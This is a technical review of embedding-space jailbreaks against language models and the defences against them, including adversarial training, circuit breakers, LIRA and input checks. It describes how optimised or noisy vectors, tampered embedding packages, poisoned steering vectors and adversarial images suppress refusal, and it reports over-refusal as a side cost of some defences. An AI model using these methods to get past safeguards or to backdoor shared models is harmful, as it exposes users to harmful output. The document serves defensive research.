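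Ordinary refusal training doesn't reliably make a model stop writing a harmful answer, even though its activations may indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the activations at the marker. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly those activations distinguished it from a harmless one.

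### Freedom to search

Fort's bit count showed that an attacker can control much more with free vectors than with tokens. If this freedom is what defeats refusal, reducing it should weaken the attack. Easley and Farquhar tested this by letting the attacker change only some of the numbers in each embedding. Attacks weakened as that share fell, but on an ordinary Gemma-2-9B they still succeeded on more than 49% of requests when the attacker controlled 112 of the 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits each, 112 numbers hold 1,792 bits, while choosing one token from even a very large vocabulary provides about 18 bits. An embedding attack therefore has far more freedom than it seems to need.

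High dimensionality also explains how a successful attack can stay so close to the original tokens. A cosine similarity of 0.99 sounds like almost no change, but it allows a sideways shift 14% as long as the embedding itself. In a space of d dimensions, a random shift of length s moves a vector only about s/√d along any particular direction. An optimised shift can move it the full distance s. For d = 3,584, √d is about 60, so a random shift would have to be about 60 times as long to have the same effect along that direction. (This treats the model's response as a straight line, which is only roughly true even for small shifts.)

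However, this freedom only helps an attacker who searches, and random noise involves no search beyond repeated tries. Chance probably doesn't explain the effect of noise either. Suppose a model refuses when a score is above some threshold, and noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. Then noise could turn refusals into compliance at most about half the time. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, requests to Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 1.8 runs to succeed, which implies an average success rate of roughly 56% per run or higher, and some of the failures were presumably garbled answers rather than refusals. The rate is only slightly above half, but it suggests that noise systematically lowers the score. Noise may interfere with how the model recognises harmful requests, which would fit the coverage argument, since the model learned to recognise harm from clean embeddings.

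### Why the request and the model's fluency survive

Several features of language models help to explain why an attack can remove refusal and leave the rest intact.

Refusal training has little effect on how a model interprets a request. Easley and Farquhar found that a standard form of this training barely changed a model's internal representations of harmful instructions. They call their comparison a loose check, but it suggests that the training mostly adds a late step that diverts the model to a safe answer. An attack that blocks this step leaves the earlier processing in place.

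Refusal is also closer to a yes-or-no decision than meaning is. A small shift in the embeddings can switch the model from refusing to answering, yet may make the topic only slightly less distinct. A request usually has several words that point to the same topic, so the model can lose some detail from each and still identify what the user wants. *Embedding Poisoning* goes further and argues that harmful intent is encoded in particular dimensions of an embedding, which an attacker can change without destroying the rest of its meaning.

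The model's own output also helps keep the answer fluent, because it re-enters the input as ordinary token embeddings. The altered vectors therefore make up a shrinking share of the input as the answer grows. If the answer begins by restating the request, the input then includes an unaltered statement of the topic. This probably helps particularly with noise, where the original request stays damaged throughout.

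### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are compatible because they concern different stages. Coverage explains why training leaves the weakness in place, narrow and shallow refusal describe what training produces, and dimensionality explains why an attacker can find the weakness easily.

Narrow and shallow refusal may even have the same cause. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined the gradient from the first token of a refusal in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. At the last layer, that gradient is

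g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector for the first token of the refusal, and Wp is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If every training example begins with the same word, every gradient contains the same −w_r, so training keeps pushing the activations in much the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. For the first tokens, it is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. Ten equally common openings would give 10. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", both of which start with "I". If its training examples opened similarly, their stable rank was at most about 1.04. When Labunets fine-tuned the small model with more varied openings,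 removing a single direction became less effective. This is good evidence for a link, but only in one model with a billion parameters.

Refusal training does not have to be shallow either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and finds the largest changes around that decision rather than in the first few tokens.

A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would take one base model and give four copies refusal training on the same requests:

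- One copy would train in the ordinary way.
- One would train with noise added to the prompt embeddings, to improve coverage.
- One would repeatedly lose its current refusal directions and have to learn new ones, as in *Fail-Closed Alignment*, to spread refusal more widely.
- One would also train on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, as Qi and colleagues have tried, to make refusal deeper.

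The researchers would then test each copy with the same optimised vectors and noise levels to see which change helps most against which attack. If poor coverage is the main problem, training with noise should improve resistance to embedding attacks far more than resistance to text jailbreaks. If shallow refusal is the main problem, training the model to recover from harmful openings should improve resistance to both. To measure the effect of dimensionality, the researchers would vary how many numbers in each embedding the attacker controls.

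Another test takes less compute because it needs no new training. During an embedding attack, researchers could reset the activity along the known refusal directions to its usual level for that request. If the model then refuses, the attack works by suppressing that activity. Otherwise, it works in some other way.

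## Can training make a model withstand injected embeddings?

Developers can't put every possible input vector in a model's training data, but they can run an attack during training and teach the model to withstand the inputs the attack finds. This method, called adversarial training, began with image classifiers. Mazeika and colleagues built a version for language models called R2D2, which trains a model on token suffixes found by GCG. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which replaces the suffixes with perturbed embeddings that take much less computation to find.

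### How continuous adversarial training works

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input, y for the correct answer and L for the loss. The inner step looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change.

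In CAT, x is the embeddings of a harmful request, and the inner attack aims for a particular harmful answer ŷ:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p_θ(ŷ | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The attack takes ten signed gradient steps, much like the embedding attacks on finished models, but it has to keep each token's vector within a distance ε of where it started. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. (Their list of settings gives 30% for two of the five models.)

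The outer step then updates the weights to reduce

−log p_θ(y | x + δ*) + log p_θ(ŷ | x + δ*) − log p_θ(y_u | x_u)

where y is a fixed refusal and y_u is a good answer to a harmless request x_u. Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 0.01 and the harmful answer 0.2. The part of the loss that concerns the harmful request is then 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.001, it falls to 0.7 − 6.9 = −6.2. The next attack runs against the new weights, so it has to find a different weakness.

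The log probability of the harmful answer has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing its loss by making that answer less likely, long after the answer is no longer a risk. In early trials, models that did this stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut the weight of each part of the loss to almost zero once it passes a set value.

Their variant, CAPO, sets a target instead. It minimises

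(h − 1/(2β))²

where h compares the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one with the original model's odds, on a log scale. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so training aims to multiply the odds by e², or about 7, and gains nothing by going further. CAPO needs no harmless examples.

Finding one perturbation takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues report that a whole training run needs 299 times less computation with CAPO than with R2D2, and their counts imply about 708 times less with CAT. The saving in money is much smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

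### Does it help with ordinary text?

The noken author asked whether training on synthetic vectors would also reduce bad behaviour on ordinary text. CAT helps to answer this, although its vectors are optimised, not random. The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded before and after training. GCG adds suffixes, PAIR rewrites requests, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by trial and selection. The last column is the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten.

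| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
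| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Each rate comes from only 40 requests, so a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points, but most of the drops are far too large to be chance. The perturbations seem to have caused them. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's fine-tuning without the perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, falling for Gemma and rising for Phi.

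The answer to the noken author's question is a qualified yes. This is slightly surprising, because the perturbed vectors stay so close to the original words. Two unrelated embeddings of equal length are about 1.4 lengths apart, so a perturbation of at most 5% to 10% of that length will hardly ever reach another token. CAT probably makes the model's decision to refuse less sensitive to input changes in general, including changes made with real tokens, since it can't work by showing the model the words an attacker will use. PAIR had a 77.5% success rate on Mistral, so the protection doesn't always extend to a request in completely different words.

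Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest that testers could use embedding attacks in place of GCG because they take less compute. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on just four models, all versions of Gemma.

### The cost in usefulness

CAT lowered scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, by less than four points. But a model that refuses too much in conversation can still do well on such tests, because they are multiple-choice and researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a conversation.

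Other measures show larger losses. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", before CAT and 65% after it. The R2D2 model answered 42.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, like R2D2, had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. The models would refuse a command but answer the same request phrased as a polite question, whether or not it was harmful.

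In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) used a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. CAT cut the share of comparisons that Mistral-7B won from 91% to 16%, Llama-3.1-8B's share from 86% to 46%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91% to 77%. A developer would be very unlikely to release a chat model after a drop as large as Mistral-7B's. Fu and Wang trained these models themselves with somewhat different settings, so the drops don't apply exactly to the models in the table.

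### A theory of why it carries over

Fu and Wang also tried to prove that training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks on the original input. They analysed a linear transformer, a much simplified model, which sees N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker can move each of the last M examples by a distance of up to ρ. After training with radius ε, the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

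(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so the guarantee improves.

The result fits the experiments but explains them only loosely, because it gives an upper limit on the error and its attacker makes small changes to numbers instead of swapping words. The formula for the trained model shows one way a model can become robust. If the embedding matrix stays the same and ε grows, the model's prediction shrinks towards zero whatever the input. Nobody can manipulate a model that always predicts zero, but it's useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything.

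The σ's appear in the bound, so Fu and Wang proposed ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for singular values that differ widely:

β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is their average and β sets the strength of the penalty. ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful than CAT did, raising their win rates from 37% to 65% and from 16% to 29%, with slightly weaker resistance to most attacks. On the other four models, the win rate fell, most of all on Llama-3.1-8B, from 46% to 30%. The comparison also has a confounder. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself explain why two of the models stayed more useful. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 had no clear effect on either usefulness or resistance, so there is little reason to credit the penalty.

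### Broader and harder training examples

PAIR's success against some CAT models suggests training on reworded requests as well. Dékány and colleagues do this in MixAT. For half of the training batches, they start from a paraphrase that uses one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturb its embeddings as CAT does. The set of inputs the model trains on becomes

{x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

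They also used a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken if asking directly or using any of six text attacks succeeds. They checked for excessive refusals with XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model | Broken, no added training | Broken, CAT | Broken, MixAT | Harmless requests answered: none / CAT / MixAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 99% / 50% / 74% |
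| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 98% / 48% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 99% / 52% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 99% / 42% / 47% |

By this measure, CAT offers little protection against an attacker who tries several methods. MixAT offers far more, but three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Some of their resistance probably comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

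It matters that the attack adapts during training. When Dékány and colleagues computed all the perturbations in advance, on the original model, the share of broken requests doubled from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (They give the MixAT rate on Zephyr as 12.5% here but 15% in their main results, and don't explain the difference.)

In latent adversarial training, the inner attack changes the activations inside the network instead of the input embeddings, and the outer update works in much the same way. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 40% of requests to a publicly released Llama-3-8B trained this way, less than half the rate for CAT. But when they repeated the training with the public code, the rate was 67.5%. The only Zephyr version that resisted attacks reasonably well scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing.

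Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attack as it is but give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss with

τ · log( average of exp(Lᵢ/τ) )

plus a term that helps to set τ during training. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. An ordinary average gives them equal weight, but with τ = 1 the harder example gets 88% of the weight. With τ = 10 it gets only 55%.

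On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four kinds of text attack from 10% to about 5.7% when added to CAT, and from 44% to 21% when added to CAPO. One version reduced the rate on Llama-3-8B from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests instead of all of them. The main evaluations of MixAT, ER-CAT and WARDEN all use text attacks, so they don't show whether the models resist injected embeddings any better.

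### Against an attacker with no limit

CAT trains a model to resist small perturbations, and Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that this works. When they removed the limit on the size of the perturbations, an embedding attack broke every one of their trained models. They measured this by the loss on an agreeable opening, which fell to zero. An unrestricted attacker could therefore still control how the models began their answers, but the test doesn't show how many of those answers went on to be harmful.

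Another defence seemed to do much better. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) leave refusal alone and try to disrupt the model while it writes harmful text. They compare the activations of the model in training, a_new, with those of the original, a_old, and minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

on harmful text: max(0, cos(a_new, a_old))

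on harmless text and refusals: ‖a_new − a_old‖

The loss on harmful text pushes the new activations towards right angles with the old ones, so that the later layers can no longer use them to continue the answer. Many training examples contain a harmful answer without the request that led to it, so the model learns to react to what it is writing, however the user got it to start. This makes the defence well suited to fixing shallow refusal.

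Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the success rate of embedding attacks from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral-7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama-3-8B, while MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, then tested the same two models with a stronger attack. A more reliable optimiser and a better starting point raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of those answers succeeded, the rate was 100% on both models.

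Part of that last jump comes from counting differently, so the fairest comparison with the original 15.7% and 9.6% is 57.2% and 51.7%, which are still far higher. For someone with a downloaded model, 100% is the more relevant figure. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, although other answers to the same request were harmful. The true rate may be under 100%, but probably not by much.

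Undefended models also reach 100% under this procedure, so it can't show whether circuit breakers make an attack harder. Other tests suggest that they make attacks somewhat harder. Simko, Pandey and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker models for *Training with Honeypots* (2026) and scored the answers with several judges. The table compares results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Test | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers | What counts as success |
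| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues | 80.4% | 9.6% | One answer, HarmBench's judge |
| Schwinn and Geisler, better optimisation | not reported | 51.7% | One answer, HarmBench's judge |
| Schwinn and Geisler, full attack | not reported | 100% | Any of 20 answers, HarmBench's judge |
| Easley and Farquhar | 93.8% | 65.6% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Simko and colleagues | 78% | 48.8% | HarmBench's judge |
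| Simko and colleagues | 36% | 12.2% | A judge told to look for usable instructions |
| Simko and colleagues | 98% | 97.6% | WildGuard, another judge model |

The last three rows come from the same experiment, but the result for the defended model ranges from 12% to 98% depending on the judge. One possible reason is that a circuit-breaker model often produces broken text instead of a refusal. Easley and Farquhar gave their own judge a separate category for nonsense, because a judge without one might class such text as harmful.

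### Why weak attacks make a defence look strong

A failed attack shows only that one search found no embedding that works. The success rate in a test is therefore a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is, and the true vulnerability can be much higher.

An attack may fail because its optimiser takes steps of the wrong size and gets stuck. Schwinn and Geisler found that the original attack on circuit breakers was very sensitive to step size. A defence can also make the gradient less informative without removing the inputs that produce harmful output. An attack may also get past the refusal and then fail for unrelated reasons. Without their changes to the starting point, Schwinn and Geisler saw models write the agreeable opening and then continue with meaningless filler, which the original evaluation would have counted as a success for the defence.

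Schwinn and Geisler suggest using unrestricted embedding attacks as a sanity check. If an attacker who can set every input number still fails, the most likely explanation is that the attack is weak. The rule comes from image classification, where an unrestricted attacker can replace the whole picture. Schwinn and Geisler accept that it might not apply exactly to language models. An attacker can force a language model to begin its answer a certain way, but the model still has to generate the rest, so in principle it could start to comply and then reliably stop. The results so far give little reason to believe that any current model does this.

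Simko and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed and try to make the resulting answers less useful. They train a model to prefer "honeypot" answers, which look harmful but contain no workable instructions, over real harmful answers. Adding this training to circuit breakers cut the share of embedding attacks that produced usable instructions from 12.2% to 7.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 6.1% to 2.4% on Qwen-3-8B. The automated judge that scored these answers had been told to treat honeypots as unusable, so human ratings are better evidence. People rated the Qwen model's answers to text attacks 0.84 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, down from 1.95. The training did not consistently help when the attacker optimised vectors on a collection of real harmful answers, though an attacker who has such a collection has less need of the model.

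### Changing how the model reads a request

Easley and Farquhar train the model's processing of the request itself, which refusal training seems to leave mostly unchanged. In their method, latent instruction representation alignment (LIRA), they take a harmful request that the original model refuses, b, and the same request with an added bypass that makes the model comply, m. Training then minimises

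KL( p₀(r | b) ‖ p_θ(r | m) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, r is the original model's refusal and p₀ gives the original model's probabilities. The model therefore learns to respond to the bypassed request as it did to the plain one. A similar term keeps its behaviour on ordinary requests unchanged.

A model could satisfy this loss just by learning to write refusals. To prevent that, Easley and Farquhar block the weight updates that come from processing the answer, so the model has to change how it processes the request.

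The adversarial version, AdLIRA, uses the model's own early layers as the attacker. It alternates between training the first third of the layers to find new internal representations that bring the harmful answers back and training the middle third to neutralise them. CAT limits its attacks to a ball around each embedding, but AdLIRA's attacks can use any representation the early layers can produce.

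The table shows how often an embedding attack succeeded when it could change every dimension of the request's embeddings, and how often each model refused a harmless request.

| Defence | Gemma 2 9B, attack success | Gemma, false refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Llama, false refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The released model's own safety training | 95.3% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
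| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 2.3% | 65.6% | 3.9% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 0.8% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 0.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |

AdLIRA roughly halved the attack's success rate on Gemma and cut it by more than two-thirds on Llama, with no false refusals and almost no loss on MMLU. If these results hold up, it offers a much better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT or MixAT. The attack succeeded even less often on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, at 9.6%, but that model lost 5.9 points on MMLU.

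However, at each step, the attack in these tests ignored every gradient entry smaller than a set threshold. Easley and Farquhar explain that without this restriction, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". So even an attacker who controlled all the dimensions couldn't use them freely, and the 49.2% and 28.1% success rates are for a weakened attack.

The handicap may also favour some defences over others. If training makes a model's gradients smaller, more of them fall below the threshold, which weakens the attack further even if the harmful inputs are still just as close. Easley and Farquhar don't show that this happened, but repeating the comparison with rescaled gradients would show whether it did. The test requests, including the harmless ones, also came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the trained models could be less resistant and wrongly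 refuse more requests on other datasets.

### Does a small training radius cover large noise?

The noise that worked best for Dubey and colleagues had 6% to 240% of the norm of the prompt's embeddings, depending on the model. CAT mostly trains with perturbations of 5% to 10%. At first sight, this suggests that CAT would protect only against the weakest noise.

The percentages aren't directly comparable. CAT's radius limits the change to each token, relative to the average embedding in the vocabulary. The noise ratio covers a whole prompt, including the padding around it, and is relative to that prompt's own embeddings.

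A bigger difference is that CAT optimises its perturbations. Random noise has to be about √d times as long to move a vector equally far in a given direction, so for d = 4,096, an optimised shift of 5% matches random noise of about 320%. If a model responded linearly to changes, training against the 5% shift would cover all the noise levels in the experiment.

However, models don't respond linearly to changes that large, and noise seems to weaken refusal systematically, not just through chance shifts in one direction. The arithmetic therefore shows only that CAT might help against noise despite its small radius. Testing this by running the noise experiment on the CAT models that are already public would take little compute.

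### Checking the input instead

Software could also stop non-token embeddings before they reach the model. The strictest check compares each incoming vector with the embedding table and accepts only exact matches, which takes almost no time if the table is indexed. A server can get the same result by accepting only text or token numbers and looking up the vectors itself, as ordinary chat services do. Either method blocks random noise and optimised vectors, but not text jailbreaks.

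A looser check that rejects only vectors far from every token would miss many attacks, because successful vectors can stay very close to the originals. Replacing each vector with that of its nearest token would work better. It would completely undo the attack by Li, Fung and colleagues, and should also remove a lot of random noise.

Exact matching would also block legitimate uses, such as soft prompts and image vectors. An operator could still allow these, for example by keeping a list of approved soft prompts and running its own image encoder on uploaded files. Users could then influence the image vectors only through the pictures they upload.

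Only someone who controls the software between the user and the model can enforce these checks. A company that hosts a model can do so easily, which is one reason Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat to proprietary models and mainly a concern for open ones. An attacker who downloads a model can delete the checks. Protection added by training is part of the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. But the attacker can retrain those weights, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA doesn't prevent misuse by someone who does.

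## Who can inject embeddings, and does the attack reach text, image and audio services?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write any numbers to its embedding layer. Schwinn and colleagues designed their attack for this situation because many harmful uses of a model, such as spreading dangerous information, need only a private copy on an ordinary computer. Users of a hosted service usually have much less control, because they send text, images or audio and the company's software turns these into vectors.

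### Why not just retrain the model?

Someone with the weights can also remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or editing out the refusal direction, and people have already published many open models with the refusals removed. It is therefore unclear whether embedding attacks on open models add anything.

Schwinn and colleagues compared their universal attack on Llama-2-7B with fine-tuning the model. They fine-tuned one copy for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations. This copy gave harmful answers to 88.8% of the requests held out for testing the universal attack, which were half of HarmBench's standard requests. The universal attack matched that rate after nine iterations and eventually reached 91.6%. It also needed less memory than fine-tuning, although the paper's "25%" could mean either a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

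The difference in success rates means little. The test half had at most 100 requests, so 2.8 percentage points is at most three requests. The vectors also had an advantage because they were optimised on requests from the same benchmark as the test, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. Fine-tuning for 50 steps on 100 examples is very light, and a longer run on more suitable data would probably do at least as well as the vectors. The attack seems about as effective as a quick fine-tune and uses somewhat fewer resources.

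The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a user can apply the vectors to one request and leave them out of the next. A block of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each takes up about 160 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The attack also needs no harmful text to learn from, only requests and reply openings that agree to them.

Injecting embeddings gives an attacker little that fine-tuning would not. Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful knowledge it lacks, whereas injected vectors can only draw on what the model already knows or make it repeat what the attacker already knows. In the comparison by Dubey and colleagues, removing a refusal direction inside the model succeeded more often than optimised embeddings did. A developer who releases weights already has to assume that someone will remove the refusals. Embedding attacks would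 matter more if developers learned to make weights resist fine-tuning, because the attacks might well still work on those models.

Embedding attacks are more clearly useful for testing. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do once its refusals are gone, and an embedding attack gives a quick first estimate without retraining a copy. As with tests of unlearning, this only works if the target text doesn't contain the answer.

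### Tampering with a model that someone else will run

Unchanged weights are a bigger advantage when the attacker wants other people to run the model. *Embedding Poisoning* describes how an attacker could take a popular open model and look for small changes to the embeddings of dangerous words that stop it from refusing. The attacker would then share the model with added code that applies those changes when a matching request comes in. The weights are identical to the original's and the model handles other requests normally, so neither checking the weights nor trying out the model is likely to reveal the tampering. If a company builds a chatbot on this package, its users can get answers that the original model would have refused to give.

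The attack, called SEP, succeeded on an average of 96.43% of 150 harmful requests across six open models. The rate was above 98% on five of them, which puts the sixth, Gemma-7B, below 89%. (The same study also tested the appended vectors of Schwinn and colleagues. Their success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from nearly 100% to 74% when the judges considered the whole answer, and it averaged 57% across the six models.)

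SEP's rate probably overstates the danger from a tampered package. In the tests, SEP searched for a change separately for each request, averaging about 42 queries to the model. A package would have to rely on changes that the attacker had found in advance, and a user's request might not match any of them. The victim also has to run code that came with the model, and an attacker who can arrange that could do worse things, such as stealing data. Comparing the code as well as the weights with the original release would expose the change.

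Steering vectors give attackers a similar opening, although they act on a model's activations instead of its input embeddings. People share these vectors along with the example texts used to make them. A vector for writing in lower case, for instance, is made much as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, but with prompts that do and don't ask for lower case. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) replaced 4–6% of the tokens in such texts, mostly with near-synonyms, choosing replacements that turned the resulting vector towards the direction that suppresses refusal. A user who recalculated the vector from the published texts would get exactly the same one, because the texts themselves had been altered.

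They tested four harmless attributes, including lower case and writing in Spanish, on two open models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20–55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. In most cases the poisoned vectors also produced the advertised attribute about as well as the clean ones. Three judge models voted on each answer and were told to count incoherent text as safe, so garbled output is unlikely to have inflated the rates. With one of the clean vectors, 25% of the answers were harmful, which fits the earlier evidence that harmless steering can weaken refusal by accident.

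Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction closed about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors. The same defence undid much less of the damage from ordinary steering in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. It probably worked better here because the attack targeted the very direction that the defence removes. An attacker who expected this defence could target another direction.

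### Services that accept only text

Schwinn and colleagues optimised vectors on an open model and replaced each one with the nearest token, to produce text that an attacker could send to an ordinary text-only chat service. The text didn't work as an attack, and earlier researchers had found the same.

To see why, suppose an attack on the toy vocabulary has found the point (0.5, 0.5). The nearest token is "dog", at (0.9, 0.4). The toy layer turns the attack's point into (1.5, 0) and "dog" into (2.2, 0.5), so the later layers receive quite different inputs.

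A less direct method had more success. Schwinn and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a universal block of vectors and asked it to write text jailbreaks for requests that had not been used to optimise the block. The model generally declined without the vectors, but with them it wrote 200 candidates per request, one at each iteration of the optimisation. These had a success rate of 43.6%, apparently against an ordinary copy of Llama-2. Three of the four token-level attacks in the same study did worse on that model.

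However, with 200 candidates per request, each candidate would need only about a 0.3% chance of success to produce this result, assuming every request were equally hard and one working candidate were enough. A hosted service could notice someone who sends 200 jailbreak attempts for every question. The vectors only stop the writing model from refusing, so any open model without refusals could do the same job. The experiment shows one way an attacked open model can help someone attack a text service, but the threat isn't specific to embeddings.

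### Do optimised vectors work on other models?

Some services accept vectors or pictures but keep their weights private, so an attacker has to optimise against a different model and hope that the result also works on the target. Text jailbreaks often transfer in this way. In 2023, for example, suffixes optimised with GCG on open models also worked on several commercial chatbots.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's input data can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representations do not unless the two models arrange their representations similarly. Input embeddings count as representations here because each model learns its own embedding table.

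They first prove this for a simple case. Suppose one network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and calculates its output as w · φ(x). A second network uses the rotated representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with Qᵀw. The rotations cancel out, so the two networks give the same output for every x, and any attack on x works equally well on both. Now let the attacker add a vector δ to the representation instead:

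change in the first output = w · δ

change in the second output = w · (Qδ)

Suppose w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn. Then the first output changes by 1, but Qδ is (0, 1), so the second output doesn't change.

When two networks differ only by a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first changes the second's output by about √(2/(πH)) times as much on average, and in the wrong direction half the time. With H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%. By the paper's own formula, this average falls in proportion to 1/√H, although the paper calls the decline exponential; the chance of a strong effect does fall exponentially. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the proof illustrates the idea but doesn't predict how often transfer will fail.

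Their experiment with language models gives more direct evidence. A vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit into a model that expects 3,584, so they grouped eight models into three sets by vector length. They optimised a universal block of vectors on one model and inserted it into the others in its group. GPT-4.1-mini rated how much the answers would help someone with harmful intent. The vectors almost never made the other models more harmful, even when they had worked well on the original. However, success on the original model varied a lot between runs, which limits how much the experiment can show.

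The exception was fine-tuned versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. Attacks on one version regularly worked on the others. The representations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret may therefore offer little protection if the original model is public, since an attacker can optimise the attack on the original.

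### Images

Pictures give outsiders a way to put non-token embeddings into a service that accepts no vectors. If x stands for the pixels, g for the encoder and P for the projection to the language model's width, the model receives

e = P g(x)

The user chooses the picture x but not the vectors e, so they can only reach vectors that some picture produces. This restriction comes from the encoder, which may not map any picture to a given set of vectors, even when the picture contains more numbers than the vectors do. A colour image of 896 × 896 pixels contains about 2.4 million numbers, while the 256 vectors that Gemma 3 makes from it would contain about a million if each had 4,096.

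An attacker who has all the weights can still optimise the pixels by gradient descent through the encoder. Rounding the optimised pixels only slightly weakens the attack, because each colour value usually has 256 levels and so moves by at most 0.2% of its range. Images therefore suit this kind of attack much better than text, where the nearest token can be a long way from an optimised vector.

Freely chosen vectors can do anything that a picture in the same position can do, and possibly more. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* to defend multimodal models. They train the models against optimised vectors in place of pictures, which avoids running the image encoder, and report that the trained models also resist attacks with real images.

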